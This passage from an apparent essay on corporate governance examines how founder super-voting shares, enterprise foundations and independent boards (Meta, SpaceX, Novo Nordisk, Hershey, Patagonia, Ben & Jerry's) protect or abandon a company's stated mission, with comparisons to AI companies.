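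Google's AI principles show how easily a company can withdraw a promise when nobody outside its management has to agree. Google published them in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, and included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development.

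That argument may be right, and many people who worry about AI also want democracies to have the best systems. But the pledge was only a company policy, so the people it restrained could decide when it no longer applied. Page and Brin could have used their votes to press the board for a different decision, but nothing obliged them to. To help the pledge survive a change of opinion among its managers, Google could have written it into the company's charter or given an outside body a veto over its removal.

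### Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Zuckerberg holds much the same kind of shares as Google's founders, and enough of them to decide most votes alone. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), he controls 99.8% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and 60.8% of all votes. His shares make up about 13.5% of the company's total.

Eleven of Meta's twelve directors are independent of management under stock exchange rules, and they have the legal power to dismiss Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive. But he would still be a shareholder with the power to remove them. They may well give him useful advice that he takes, but he would win a serious disagreement.

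Mark Zuckerberg's votes insulate him from investors. Meta's shares lost $214 billion in value in October 2025 after its AI spending alarmed investors, according to a shareholder proposal in the company's proxy statement. A chief executive without such voting power might lose the job after a fall of that size. Meta also spent about $21 billion, or 18% of its 2025 costs, on Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. Zuckerberg can keep funding such projects for as long as he believes in them.

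Zuckerberg holds a larger share of Meta's votes than of its equity, so he can make decisions whose financial cost falls mostly on other shareholders. If a safer product reduced Meta's profits by $10 billion, he would bear about $1.35 billion of the loss and they would bear the rest. This makes him freer to protect the public, but also freer to waste money, and it does not make him more likely to choose well.

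Shareholders regularly ask Zuckerberg to give up some of this power. At Meta's May 2026 meeting, they voted on a proposal for the board to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records about 1.3 billion votes in favor and 3.6 billion against. Zuckerberg alone has about 3.4 billion votes. The blog post *Meta AGM Results* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) recalculates the results without his votes, assuming he cast all of them against the shareholders' proposals, as the board recommended.

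| Proposal in 2026 | Official support | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold an annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results for each class of shares | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on antisemitism and hate | 6.6% | 21.3% |
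| Report on linking executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Supporters of the proposal for equal votes put outside support at 84% in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, and at 88% in 2025. Even if Zuckerberg's votes had been excluded and the proposal had passed, it would not have changed the shares' voting rights by itself, because it only asked the board to act. Changing those rights would have required a charter amendment, on which the Class B holders, in practice Zuckerberg, would normally have had a separate vote.

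Outside shareholders do not seem to want Zuckerberg gone. In the blogger's recount, 79.4% of their votes supported him as a director. John Elkann, an independent director, got only 44.6% of their votes, but Zuckerberg's votes kept him on the board. Most outsiders apparently want the power to remove their chief executive, roughly as investors at other companies can, but don't want to use it yet.

Zuckerberg is not the only obstacle to a more responsible policy at Meta. Outside shareholders mostly supported proposals that would give them more power or information, but they rejected every proposal about harm to the public, including the one on child safety by about eight to one. Some of them may care about child safety but dislike using executive pay to promote it. If Meta had given every share one vote before the meeting, all of the proposals about public harm would still have failed.

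Outside shareholders came closer to backing one of these causes in 2025, when more than 46% of independent votes supported a proposal on online hate, according to its supporters' count in ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026). The supporters had submitted it before January 2025, when Meta ended its third-party fact-checking program in the United States and cut back much of its content moderation. A similar proposal won less than half as much outside support in 2026.

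Meta made that change without much outside scrutiny. According to the proposal for equal votes, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about users' posts, complained that the company had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The Oversight Board can criticize a policy, but it cannot vote on directors and could not make Meta restore the old policy.

### The child-safety settlement

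Meta's stated principles include keeping people safe and preventing harm. The most expensive test of those principles came from outside the company, when a group of states sued Meta in 2023. They alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and had hidden the risks. Meta denied the allegations. In August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial, it agreed to settle with the coalition, which had grown to 52 attorneys general.

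NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) put the settlement's cost at up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta put it at about $18 billion, with $5.3 billion dependent on TikTok and YouTube taking similar steps, according to *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026). By either figure, the yearly payments would average about 2% of Meta's 2025 operating income. The deal still needed a judge's approval when the parties announced it.

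The changes to the apps may matter more than the money. Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either one. An independent auditor would have wide access to Meta's information and the right to speak to the attorneys general. On this one subject, the settlement would add an outside check that Meta's governance lacked, because Zuckerberg could not dismiss the auditor by voting his shares.

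Zuckerberg could have made most of these changes years earlier, whatever investors thought. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Reuters connected the settlement with Meta's years of resistance to activists who had raised child safety at its annual meetings. The settlement does not prove the states' allegations, but it suggests that a founder's freedom from investors gives little protection to people harmed by a policy the founder supports.

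Competition probably made the decision harder, because a company that limits teenagers to two hours may lose them to an app that doesn't. The settlement's terms reflect this risk. According to NPR, the daily limit would fall to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agreed to similar measures, and Meta would pay more.

### xAI drops its public benefit

Musk started xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Those reporting rules are stricter than Delaware's, but the purpose was so broad that it probably would have ruled out few products, if any.

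xAI gave up the status in May 2024, after about a year. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes the change, which came to wide attention only the following year, when CNBC found it in state records. Musk was then in a legal fight with OpenAI. Dropping the status probably removed few real limits on what xAI could do, since courts give the directors of such companies a lot of room. But it ended the duty to publish a yearly report, which would have given outsiders some evidence of how seriously xAI took its purpose.

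xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, and SpaceX then acquired the combined business, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). By 2026, an employee who had joined xAI in 2023 because of its public benefit would have been working for a rocket and satellite company that also ran a social network.

SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the offering and, according to an amended filing, about 82.4% after it, Fortune (2026) reported. That was enough to elect or remove most of the board, which left new shareholders with almost no say in his later decisions. It also exempted SpaceX from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the $80 billion it planned to raise, partly to repay debt held by X Corp. and by xAI's investors, so the new shareholders were helping to pay for Musk's earlier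 decisions.

Musk's position is even stronger than Zuckerberg's. Officials who oversee large investment funds pointed out in a letter of protest that only the Class B shares can vote to remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Musk controls those shares, so he can lose these posts only if he votes against himself, according to Fortune (2026). If the Class B shares he sold became ordinary ones, as usually happens in such companies, he could sell most of his stake, still control the remaining Class B shares, and keep his jobs with a minority of the company's total votes.

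This makes Musk about as secure as a guardian can be, but nothing requires him to act as one. SpaceX's investors have to trust him to use his control well, and he has already shown at xAI how quickly he can abandon a formal commitment to the public.

### Should founder control expire?

Many investors want super-voting shares to have a sunset clause, a rule in the charter that turns them into ordinary shares after a set time or event. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, recommends a seven-year limit. The proposal for equal votes at Meta suggested the same period.

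Research has not settled whether dual-class structures, which give some shares more votes than others, hurt a company's share price. Page told investors in 2004 that some academic studies had found no harm and others had found a negative effect. Meta's board claimed in 2026 that various studies show such structures do not hinder performance, but its members owe their seats to the founder and are not the best judges. Comparisons are also difficult because founders can usually demand extra votes only when investors badly want their shares, and a business that strong might do well despite its voting structure.

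A study of share prices, however good, could not show whether founder control protects a mission. Shares might trade at a discount because investors expect the founder to waste money, or because they expect the founder to give up profits for the public's safety. Supporters of a mission guardian would welcome only the second, but both would lower the price.

The argument for a time limit on founder control is that the reasons for trusting a founder tend to weaken over time. When a company goes public, its founder usually understands the product better than anyone and has most of their wealth in the company. Twenty years later, the company may depend on a different technology, and the founder may have other interests and a much smaller stake. The founder still has the same votes unless the charter changes them.

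If founder control had expired seven years after listing, it would have ended at Google in 2011 and at Meta in 2019. Founders would then not have controlled Google when it refused DeepMind's independence and dropped its weapons pledge, or Meta when it ended fact-checking. It is far from clear that these decisions would have been better, because control would have passed to ordinary investors, and those at Meta have shown little interest in proposals about harm to the public. A sunset clause protects investors from a founder, but to protect a mission as well, it would have to transfer the founder's power to another guardian, such as a trust.

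A clause can also end the extra votes after an event instead of on a date, such as when the founder leaves management or sells below a certain stake. Anthropic's founders, who will vote as a group, have a rule of this kind that begins to apply when only two of them or their successors remain. An event-based clause lets a committed founder keep the extra votes, but only changes that other people can observe will trigger it, and they may not be able to observe a founder's loss of interest in the mission.

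A founder can also sell shares without losing control. If his shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, he can keep a majority with just over one-eleventh of the equity. With 9.1%, he would have 91 votes for every 100 shares in the company, against 90.9 for everyone else. If the shares he sold converted to one-vote shares, Zuckerberg could sell nearly a third of his stake and still outvote all other shareholders. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, he would receive about $65 billion. He would then bear an even smaller share of any losses his decisions caused.

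Founders and their families may also sell control. In his 2004 letter, Page praised three newspaper companies, The New York Times Company, The Washington Post Company and Dow Jones, whose share structures had let them concentrate on serious journalism. Super-voting shares had kept unwanted buyers away for decades, but they could not stop the holders from choosing to sell. The family that controlled Dow Jones sold it to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation in 2007, and The Washington Post Company sold its newspaper to Jeff Bezos in 2013.

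A founder's death raises the same problem. A charter can cancel the founder's extra votes at death, which returns control to investors, or let them pass to someone who may know little about the company. About a third of Zuckerberg's Class B shares belong to a company owned by a trust of which he is the only trustee. If he died, a new trustee would take over those shares and would normally owe duties to the trust's beneficiaries, not to Meta's mission or its users.

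## Foundations and trusts that own companies: Novo Nordisk, Hershey and Patagonia

Some founders have given their controlling shares to a foundation or trust to keep control from passing to heirs or buyers. The practice is most common in Northern Europe. J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to secure the future of his Danish brewery and pay for scientific research, according to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*. Foundations now control nearly 1,000 Danish companies. Researchers call these owners industrial or enterprise foundations. Their history provides much more evidence than that of AI companies, which have had guardians for only a few years.

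### How a foundation keeps control

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, with little more than a quarter of the equity. The company's B shares trade publicly in Copenhagen and New York and carry a tenth of the votes of A shares of the same face value. The Foundation's holding company, Novo Holdings, owns all the A shares. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, these made up 24.07% of the share capital and 76.02% of the votes in November 2024. Novo Holdings also owned some B shares, which raised its totals to 28.05% of the capital and 77.28% of the votes.

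A bidder who bought every Novo Nordisk share that the foundation doesn't control would own about 72% of the company but have only about 23% of the votes. The foundation could still outvote the bidder in every election of directors.

At a founder-controlled company, the bidder could offer the founder a fortune for the remaining votes. But the Foundation's articles of association forbid it and Novo Holdings to sell the A shares. Novo Nordisk cannot give all its shares equal votes either, because that would violate the same articles, which the Danish Foundation Authority has approved. A higher price therefore doesn't help the bidder. (A foundation that is free to sell its shares gives much weaker protection, as Hershey's history shows.)

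The Foundation's power over the company has limits. It can elect directors by a simple majority, but amending Novo Nordisk's articles requires two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting. The Foundation holds 28% of the capital, so it normally needs other shareholders' support to amend them. Danish law also entitles employees to elect half as many directors as the shareholders do, and the Foundation has no vote on those seats.

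### Novo Nordisk's board in 2025

Novo Nordisk's annual report lists the Foundation's four objectives. The first is to provide a stable basis for the commercial and research activities of Novo Nordisk and related companies. The others are to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes in Denmark, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The Foundation pays for this work largely from its investments, and it awarded about 10 billion Danish kroner in 2024, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Ownership*. It also expects the companies it controls to deliver competitive financial results.

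For a long time the Foundation aimed to keep its distance from the company. Under its ownership policy, it nominates two directors and supports having a chair and a majority of directors who are independent of it. In October 2025 it departed from much of this policy. Novo Nordisk had appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, that August and was trying to revive sales of Wegovy. The board proposed to add a few directors with new skills and keep the rest for continuity, but the Foundation wanted to replace far more directors.

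The two boards could not agree, and Novo Nordisk (2025) announced a special shareholders' meeting. Helge Lund, the company's chair, said the board had taken into account that the Foundation held a majority of the votes. He and six other directors did not stand for election. At the meeting on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement, shareholders elected four replacements, including Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. Sørensen already chaired the Foundation and had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. One shareholder-elected director and four employee-elected directors stayed on.

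Investors who owned most of the company's equity could not have stopped this. Afterwards, only two of the five shareholder-elected directors counted as independent. Sørensen expected to stay for two or three years, but told investors that the arrangement was not the "governance that we want for the future", according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma’s board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*. By the spring of 2026, five of the eight shareholder-elected directors were independent, but Sørensen was still chair.

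The episode shows that a guardian without owners can act quickly and firmly, which is some evidence that such guardians don't always do too little. But it is weak evidence that a foundation will defend its mission when doing so costs money. Deccan Herald's *Who’s on Novo Nordisk’s board after major shakeup* describes a disagreement over strategy, and judging by public accounts, the two sides disagreed about how to make a drug company succeed. Better sales of Wegovy would directly serve the Foundation's first objective and help pay for the other three. A proposal to sell a profitable drug at a permanent loss in poor countries would be a harder test.

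It is too early to say whether the new board is better. Sørensen has run the company, so he knows the business unusually well. But he chairs both boards, which weakens the separation between owner and managers that research has linked to good results.

### Hershey's trustees try to sell

The trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company exists to support a school. Milton Hershey and his wife, Catherine, created it in 1909 to help orphans, and in 1918, after her death, he added the controlling shares in his company. A separate trust company manages the money. Its directors also run the school and choose their own successors.

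By 2002 the trust had about a third of the company's equity and 77% of its votes. Hershey stock made up more than 58% of the trust's assets, so a disaster at the company could have cost the school over half its endowment. That July the trust announced that it was considering selling its controlling stake to diversify its assets (Education Week, 2002). Former pupils and people in the town of Hershey protested, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court.

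Attorneys general have long supervised American charities on the public's behalf, because a charity has no shareholders and the children at a school are unlikely to sue its trustees. Attorney General Fisher argued that a sale could hurt the company's employees and the town. On 4 September, Judge Warren Morgan ordered the trust not to commit to any sale until he had decided whether it needed the court's approval. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania upheld his order two weeks later in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002).

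Morgan doubted the trustees' reasons for selling. Pennsylvania had not required older trusts such as Hershey's to diversify, and the consultant who recommended the sale did not know this. The trust had also accumulated more income than the school needed, and in 1999 the trustees had asked the same court to let them spend some of it on a new research institute. Morgan also asked why the trustees wanted to sell all of the shares when they might have sold some and kept control.

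His point about control was a good one, but the trust still had a reason to diversify, even though the school was wealthy. A trust meant to last forever has to consider what might happen to a chocolate company over the next century, and its income so far is little guide to that.

One appeal judge, Dante Pellegrini, dissented. He argued that the Hersheys had given their trustees full authority over investments, and that the attorney general could challenge a sale only after the trustees had agreed to one. If the attorney general could intervene earlier because he disliked the possible effects on the public, Pellegrini wrote, he could in effect become an extra trustee of every charity in the state. The majority decided only that Morgan had reasonable grounds to preserve the status quo while he considered the case, and did not settle how far the attorney general's powers went.

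Morgan never had to rule on the sale. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley had offered about $12.5 billion for the company, and Nestlé and Cadbury had made a lower joint bid. The trustees agreed to an out-of-court settlement and voted against selling, as Komoroski recounts in a law journal article. The trust's president told reporters that they had decided on financial grounds, although they had been "very mindful" of the injunction, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet*. In October Morgan lifted his order, which no longer had any purpose, but he required the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice if it ever again planned to sell control. He also called the trustees "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve", Just Food reported.

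Blocking the sale may not have helped the school. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hershey Co losing money while preserving its trust* (2008) found that Hershey's shareholders had earned almost nothing in five years, even with dividends, while Nestlé's had earned 19% a year, enough to turn $100 into about $239. Hershey's return looks better over a longer period. In 2016 the food company Mondelez offered $23 billion for Hershey, 84% more than Wrigley's offer, which is a gain of about 4.5% a year before dividends.

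The trustees and the attorney general were arguably defending different parts of Milton Hershey's legacy. The trustees had to fund a school, and a safer endowment would have suited its pupils. Fisher wanted to protect the town and the factory jobs, which Hershey had also cared about. Hershey built much of the town and set up other charities for its residents, but he never wrote down what his trustees should do if the school's interests conflicted with the town's.

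Supervision can prevent a guardian from making an irreversible mistake, but it also gives a politician influence over the company, so the supervisor has to be trustworthy too. Fortune (2016) reported that when Mondelez bid for Hershey, the trust was under investigation and the attorney general, who would have had a say in any sale, was also facing a controversy. The trust held 81% of the votes, so no sale was possible without it, and Hershey's board unanimously rejected the offer. That year the trust also dismissed its executive vice president, who had pleaded guilty to wire fraud involving campaign contributions.

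### Patagonia separates the votes from the money

Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, goes further than Novo Nordisk in separating control from profit. In 2022, its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all of the voting shares to the Patagonia Purpose Trust and all of the nonvoting shares to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental causes. The trust holds 2% of the equity and the nonprofit 98%, according to *AI Governance*, published by the investment firm Variant.

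Tax law explains much of this design. Eldar and Ørberg point out in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* that the nonprofit does not manage Patagonia, so its income from the company counts as passive and is exempt from income tax. An American foundation with a single main donor also faces a heavy tax if it keeps more than 20% of a business for too long. American founders therefore cannot easily copy the Danish model, in which one foundation holds the votes and receives the dividends.

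Suppose the trust has Patagonia spend an extra $10 million a year on cleaner materials, and sales do not rise. Ignoring taxes, the company then has $10 million less profit, of which $9.8 million would have belonged to the nonprofit and $200,000 to the trust. No individual loses personal wealth. The trustees still have to decide whether the environment gains more from cleaner jackets than from $9.8 million of grants, but they don't have to worry about an investor who wants a return.

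Bosch, the German engineering company, has a similar structure. Fried and Reiter report that a charitable foundation owns about 94% of its equity but has no control rights, while a separate trust has 93% of the votes. At Patagonia, the Chouinard family still guides the company, the trust and the nonprofit. The trustees may behave differently once none of them remembers why the founder gave the company away.

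### The evidence from Denmark

Foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies in Denmark. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) studied 110 foundation-owned companies there and found it "striking" that so many successful companies had owners of this kind. Economists might expect such companies to do badly, because no owner is watching the managers to protect their own money.

*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) used the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that foundation-owned companies performed slightly better than those with private or public owners. A later review, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), also drew on research from the rest of Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States. It concluded that foundation ownership is financially sustainable but needs good governance, which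 is not guaranteed.

Foundation-owned companies also seem to last. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found that foundations keep their companies for much longer than other owners do, and that these companies used more cautious financing and had higher survival rates. The cautious financing probably helps them survive, because a company with less debt can get through more bad years. But such a company may also pass up risky investments that would have been profitable.

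None of this proves that foundation ownership makes a company better, because the companies may have been unusually strong from the start. A founder is more likely to leave a foundation a thriving business than one about to fail. Suppose strong companies have a 90% chance of surviving for twenty years and weak ones 50%, whoever owns them. If foundations receive only strong companies, while other owners have equal numbers of strong and weak ones, 90% of foundation-owned companies will survive, compared with 70% of the others. Foundation ownership would then appear to raise the survival rate by 20 percentage points although it had no effect.

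The type of business matters as well. Eldar and Ørberg note that many foundation-owned companies in Europe have famous brands, like Rolex and Ikea, or sell patented medicines, like Novo Nordisk. Such companies tend to have steady profits under any owner. Comparing companies of the same size in the same industry removes some of this difference, but researchers cannot easily measure whether a founder's family already knew that the business was strong.

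Selection could plausibly explain all of a small advantage in profits, but it does not explain as well why good companies stayed good for decades under boards that no outsider could remove. If the lack of owners quickly ruined management, many of these companies would have declined, however strong they were at first. The Danish research is therefore fairly good evidence that foundation ownership need not harm a business, but much weaker evidence that it improves one.

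The definition of foundation ownership also varies. A newer study by Steen Thomsen and David Schroeder counts a foundation as an owner if it is the largest owner and has at least 10% of the votes, according to Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2022). A foundation with 10% may have influence, but other shareholders can outvote it, so results from such companies are weak evidence about mission guardians with a majority. Foundations that own companies also funded some of the research. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) acknowledges support from the Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg foundations, among others. This is a reason to want independent studies from other countries, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

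Scholars disagree about why the companies do well. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, credit the companies' sense of purpose. They argue that people work harder and cheat less for an organization whose aims they share, so it needs less supervision from shareholders. Eldar and Ørberg reply that this confuses two kinds of company. A foundation may own a business to give away its income, or control one so that the business itself pursues a social aim. Eldar and Ørberg put Novo Nordisk in the first group and argue that it maximizes its cash flows much as its competitors do. They regard Patagonia as a mixture of the two.

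The disagreement matters for AI companies. If foundation-owned companies succeed because of a shared purpose, a company with a strong public mission might gain even more from the structure. If most of them succeed because they pursue profit competently, their success does not show what would happen when a mission requires giving up profit. The Danish studies cannot settle the question because they mostly measure profits, financing and survival. Researchers would have to find cases where a foundation's purpose conflicted with profit and record what the foundation chose.

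### Would these owners reassure an AI investor?

Fried and Reiter think Hershey and Novo Nordisk should give investors in AI companies little reassurance. At both companies, they argue, the guardian's mission depends on profit. Hershey's trustees have to provide money for the school, so they would breach their duty if they chose directors who put other goals first. Hershey is also an ordinary corporation, so its directors have less freedom to sacrifice profit than those of a public benefit corporation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation can meet its first objective by keeping control of the company, and it needs dividends for the other three. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is supposed to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, which could mean stopping a profitable product.

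| | Controlling body | Its votes | Its equity | Main use of the profits | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Foundation | 77% | 28% | Research and other grants | Yes |
| Hershey (2002) | School trust | 77% | About a third | A school | Yes |
| Patagonia | Purpose trust | 100% | 2% | Environmental causes | No |

Fried and Reiter are right about the day-to-day business of these companies. Investors and the school both gain if Hershey sells more chocolate. But their interests can differ when somebody offers to buy the company. If a bidder offered twice the market price for Novo Nordisk, most investors would want to accept, but the Foundation's articles would forbid it to sell the A shares. At Hershey in 2002, the trustees were willing to sell, but the state stepped in on behalf of workers and the town. Investors in both companies may never receive the premium a buyer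 would pay for control.

This conflict is much milder than one an AI company might face. An investor who misses a takeover premium still owns shares in a business that is trying to make money. If an AI company's guardian halts its main product, an investor might lose most of their investment.

Patagonia is a harder case for the objection, because its trust exists partly to keep the company's production environmentally sustainable and can sacrifice profit to do so. A trust's control of a company can therefore survive a conflict between mission and profit, at least for the first few years. Fried and Reiter respond that Patagonia has no outside investors. The family gave up its shares voluntarily, and the nonprofit that bears the cost of the trust's decisions has much the same aims as the trust.

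That answer seems correct, though it also shows how narrow their claim is. Novo Nordisk and Hershey have investors but no severe conflict between mission and profit, while Patagonia has the conflict but no investors. The three companies therefore cannot show whether a guardian will succeed or fail when a company has both.

An AI company that copied Patagonia and did without investors would struggle to pay for its computers. Patagonia was already an established business when the family gave it away. Novo Nordisk's structure allows investors, but it would still limit how much money a company could raise. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's policy is to hold at least 25.5% of the capital. It has 28.05%, so Novo Nordisk could issue only about 10% more shares before the Foundation had to buy some of them or change its policy. This limit matters little to a profitable drugmaker, but it would be a serious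 problem for an AI developer that sells a fifth of itself in each funding round. To keep raising money, such a company would have to accept a guardian with a much smaller share of the equity, and its investors would bear nearly all of the cost of the guardian's decisions.

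## Ben & Jerry's independent board against Unilever

The independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, was a mission guardian that owned no shares. From 2000 to 2025 the consumer goods company Unilever owned the whole business and bore the cost of the board's decisions. The board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for about twenty years, then fought in public over ice cream sales in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Fried and Reiter based much of their argument about the dangers of guardians on this case.

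### The 2000 agreement

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and ran it to support progressive causes as well as to make a profit. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, which attracted buyers. Unilever paid a reported $326 million for the company in 2000, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. To win the deal, Unilever accepted a board it could not control.

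Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine. They elected one another, and only a majority of them could have one of their number removed. Fried and Reiter set out how the agreement divided authority between this self-appointing body and the owner:

| Subject | Who had authority |
|---|---|
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" and worked with the chief executive to apply it |
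| Brand | The board could block uses or licenses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity |
| Charitable giving | The board |
| Finance, operations and choice of chief executive | Unilever |
| Everything else | Unilever |

The board could therefore forbid some things, but it had no staff to carry out its decisions, because every employee ultimately reported to a chief executive whom Unilever had chosen. The agreement also let the company's social objectives evolve only in ways consistent with its "historical social mission", which the charter called progressive but nonpartisan.

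Some decisions fell under both the mission and operations. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board said it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy and conflict with the mission, and that Unilever kept the plant open. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever during these years, but they settled their disputes with the company privately.

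### The July 2021 decision

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under license since the late 1980s. He sold it in Israel and in the territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Activists began around 2014 to press the board to stop sales in the territories. Anuradha Mittal, who became the board's chair in 2018, took a growing interest in the issue, and in July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to distribution in Israeli settlements.

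On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling its ice cream in the territories was inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's license at the end of 2022. It also said it would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The chief executive had inserted that promise against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. Israeli law does not let a company refuse to sell in some places under Israeli control while selling in others, so leaving the territories probably meant leaving Israel too.

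More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued both companies in the United States, customers brought two class actions in Israel, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

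Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him what he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories permanently. He received the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones, but not the English trademarks. The board sued Unilever the following week for breaking the 2000 agreement.

### From settlement to separation

That lawsuit ended in December 2022 with a partly confidential settlement. Unilever agreed to make two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. Mittal would choose the groups, and Unilever could refuse consent only on reasonable grounds. In a later amendment, Unilever promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers or otherwise support them.

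The settlement soon caused a new dispute. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose because they supported boycotts of Israel, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable in March 2024. She then chose two others with similar views, and Unilever refused again. In November 2024 the board filed a second lawsuit, accusing Unilever of threatening to dismantle the board and of blocking four attempts to speak about Israel and Gaza on social media. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, saying the trustees had resisted an audit.

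In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Unilever kept 19.9% of the shares, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years they had already served, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and only the owner's two appointees stayed. Magnum maintains that it removed nobody, because the directors had become ineligible to serve.

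The former directors and the foundation challenged these changes in court. On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He ruled that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf. They could still contest the new eligibility rules, and the claims over missed payments went ahead.

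Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes their experience in civil rights, free speech, and environmental and economic justice. Cohen said the company had added them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments complied with the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The old board did not choose the new directors, who may still turn out to be independent-minded.

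By late October the founders were exploring a deal to make Ben & Jerry's employee-owned. Magnum said the brand was not for sale, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération visant à séparer la marque de son propriétaire*. Cohen admitted he could only try to build public pressure on Magnum to sell.

### Fried and Reiter's thesis

Investors usually control the people who run a company by replacing them or tying their pay to results. Fried and Reiter call guardians like the Ben & Jerry's board "agents without principals" and point out that neither method works on them. Investors cannot replace people who choose their own successors, and nobody can measure a benefit to society well enough to tie pay to it.

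Fried and Reiter accept the standard critique that such guardians will do too little, but argue that their freedom from investors can also lead them to do too much. A director who loses no money and cannot be dismissed may take an expensive stand that is unlikely to succeed, or use the company's mission to pursue a personal cause.

Fried and Reiter argue that if a guardian costs investors money but advances the mission, the arrangement has arguably worked as intended. It clearly fails when the guardian harms investors and also defeats the mission as the guardian sees it, which they call "double trouble". They call the chance of this happening "Ben & Jerry's risk". They also find double trouble in OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, and they think Anthropic lowered the risk by letting a large majority of stockholders abolish its trust.

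The risk may also grow over time. The first independent directors had served quietly on Ben & Jerry's old board, and nobody in 2000 would have expected their successors to fight Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*) that a governance arrangement has to work even when the successors are less congenial than the people it starts with.

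Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI, unlike ice cream, could pose a major threat to humanity, so guardians at AI companies might do society some good. But they doubt that one or two guarded companies would achieve much, because their rivals would take up any profitable project they abandoned. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. (Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.)

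### What the dispute cost Unilever

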